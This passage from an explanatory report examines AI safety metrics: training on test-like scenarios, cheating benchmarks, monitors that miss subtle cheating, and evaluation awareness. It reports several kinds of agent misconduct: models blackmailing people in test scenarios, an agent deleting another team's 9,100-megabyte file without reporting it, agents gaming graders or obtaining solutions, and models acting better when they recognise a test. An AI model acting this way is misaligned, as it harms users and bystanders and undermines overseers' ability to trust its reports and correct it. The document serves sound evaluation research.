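| Situations like the tests, with responses that avoid misbehaving | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with responses that also reason about ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

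The last two rows look equal on these tests alone, but training on test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. The model trained to give advice had the best overall result on an older version of that audit, even though in its training conversations the user, not the AI, had to decide what to do.

Rewriting the advice to fit Claude's constitution was essential. Without that step, the rate on the tests was 19%. In a different experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

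Two released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations resembling the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like situations. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

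Developers should keep some safety metrics out of training. Anthropic's researchers consider it risky to train directly on a test because doing so makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. Withheld metrics let developers check whether an improvement extends beyond the metrics used in training.

A withheld metric is only useful if it has different flaws from the ones used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their results with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. It missed some of the over-optimisation that PaLM 2, a differently trained judge, detected.

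Withheld metrics also become less reliable when developers use them to choose between models. A developer who tries 50 training datasets and keeps the one with the best audit result has selected on the audit, even without training on it. Anthropic's researchers describe going through many variants of their datasets, guided by tests that they had kept out of training, so the final rates on those tests are probably somewhat too favorable. A careful developer would keep a further set of tests that plays no part in choosing between versions, and run it only on the model about to be released.

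### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models, and its score is the percentage of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

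| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan (2026) pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also runs private evaluations for AI developers.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be luck. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, partly because an average over scenarios hides how the cheating is distributed. A model with a rate of 4% might cheat in one run out of 25 in every scenario, or it might cheat every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. The second model would be easier to fix and safer to use elsewhere, but its score would depend heavily on which scenarios the evaluator included. If it always cheats in 4% of all possible scenarios, there is about a 36%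 chance that a new set of 25 would include none of them and the model would score 0%.

The rate also gives a trivial shortcut the same weight as a deleted file, and it depends on how many chances to cheat an agent gets. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents get such chances many times a day. At 0.8% per chance, an agent with 100 independent chances would cheat at least once about 55% of the time.

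Another benchmark, CheatBench from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 best, with an 11% probability of cheating, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Muse Spark 1.3 came second with 39%, and Grok had 78%. Both benchmarks place Opus 5.5 near the top and Grok near the bottom, which is some evidence that they measure related things. But Opus 5.5 cheats almost three times as often on one as on the other, so neither figure is the model's general cheating rate. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

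A model's cheating rate does not show how safe its developer's models are in other ways. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate in the table, but two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

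Evaluators can count only the cheating they detect. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a language model read complete records of agents' reasoning and actions. It treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds because the model probably missed some cases. Its American counterpart, CAISI, searched its own evaluation logs with a similar tool and found agents that had obtained the solutions or gamed the grader.

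Suppose one model cheats in 10% of runs and the monitor catches 80% of those, giving a measured rate of 8%. Another model cheats in 16% of runs but less obviously, so the monitor catches only 40% of those. Its measured rate is 6.4%, so it ranks better despite cheating more often. Mazeika warns that training can accidentally produce models like the second by rewarding cheating that a monitor misses.

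*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into its tasks so that a program can tell for certain whether an agent used one. The program can't detect the use of loopholes that nobody thought of.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises the test. Researchers study this in three main ways. They search the model's output for remarks about being tested, train a classifier on the model's internal activations to distinguish tests from real use, or give the model the same task in two wordings and compare its behaviour.

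Each method measures something slightly different. Counting remarks misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. A classifier can succeed, as one did for all six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, even if the information it reads doesn't affect what the model does. Comparing two wordings measures behaviour, provided nothing else differs between them.

That condition is hard to meet. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks worded as an exam and as everyday work. The exam-like prompts lengthened its reasoning by hundreds of characters to more than a thousand, with little or no consistent gain in accuracy. On code repair tasks, they improved the formatting of the model's answers but not the repairs. However, the exam-like prompts also asked the model to show its work, while the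 everyday ones asked for only the answer. The model may simply have followed these instructions, so the experiment is better evidence that wording affects scores than that the model knew it was being tested.

For safety scores, the size of the effect depends on how often a model recognises a test and how much this changes its behaviour:

measured rate = *q* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *q*) × (rate when it does not)

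where *q* is the share of test runs in which it does. If a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and in none of the others, its measured rate is 7% when *q* is 0.3 and 1% when *q* is 0.9. A new version that was merely better at spotting tests would look seven times safer. If recognition makes no difference to behaviour, *q* doesn't matter, and the finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behaved much the same after remarking on a test is closer to this case.

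Recognizing a test could even make a model's score look worse. Anthropic's researchers suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 took the blackmail scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction often do. In a sabotage test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. A model that realizes such a scenario is artificial might play the villain because nothing seems to be at stake.

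There is therefore no single figure for how common evaluation awareness is or how far it distorts safety scores. Both depend on the model, on how realistic the test is and on how the researchers decide what counts as recognition. A developer can at least rule out prior exposure to the test as a source of awareness. Anthropic ran most of its experiments on models whose pretraining ended before the company published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it, although they could still have noticed that it looked contrived.

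### Checking safety metrics against ordinary use

Even the audit in Anthropic's experiments used artificial situations. It shows that good behaviour carried over from one kind of test to another, which is encouraging, but a model could pass both and still behave differently in real use.

Public complaints give a rough idea of what tests leave out. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories. Of these reports, 43% involved agents that did more than the user had asked, while only 6% involved reward hacking, so a test of cheating alone would miss most of these complaints. The reports are unverified, though, and can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks went well or how often an agent cheated without the user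 noticing.

A better check would be to draw a random sample of ordinary work sessions, with users' consent, and look for the behaviour that the test counts. If two models' true rates of cheating were 0.8% and 4.1% of their chances to cheat, an evaluator would need about 340 independent chances per model to have an 80% probability of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If only one session in 50 offered such a chance, the evaluator would need about 17,000 sessions per model. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of sessions would raise about 170 false alarms per model, compared with about 3 real cases for the better model and 14 for the worse one, so people would have to read every flagged session.

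Even this would not be enough for rare and serious behaviour. An evaluator who found no sabotage in 3,000 independent sessions could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.1%. At a rate below that limit, an agent that handles a million sessions a year could still commit sabotage hundreds of times a year.

For more common kinds of misbehaviour, the evaluator could use each new model's test score to publish a forecast of its rate in ordinary use, then compare the forecast with the sample after release. The forecasts would have to hold for models whose developers knew about the test and, as with the strongest kind of surrogate endpoint in medicine, for changes in training. If a developer halved a model's cheating rate on the test, its rate in ordinary work also fell by about half, and the same happened with other models and training methods, the test would still be measuring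 behaviour in ordinary use.
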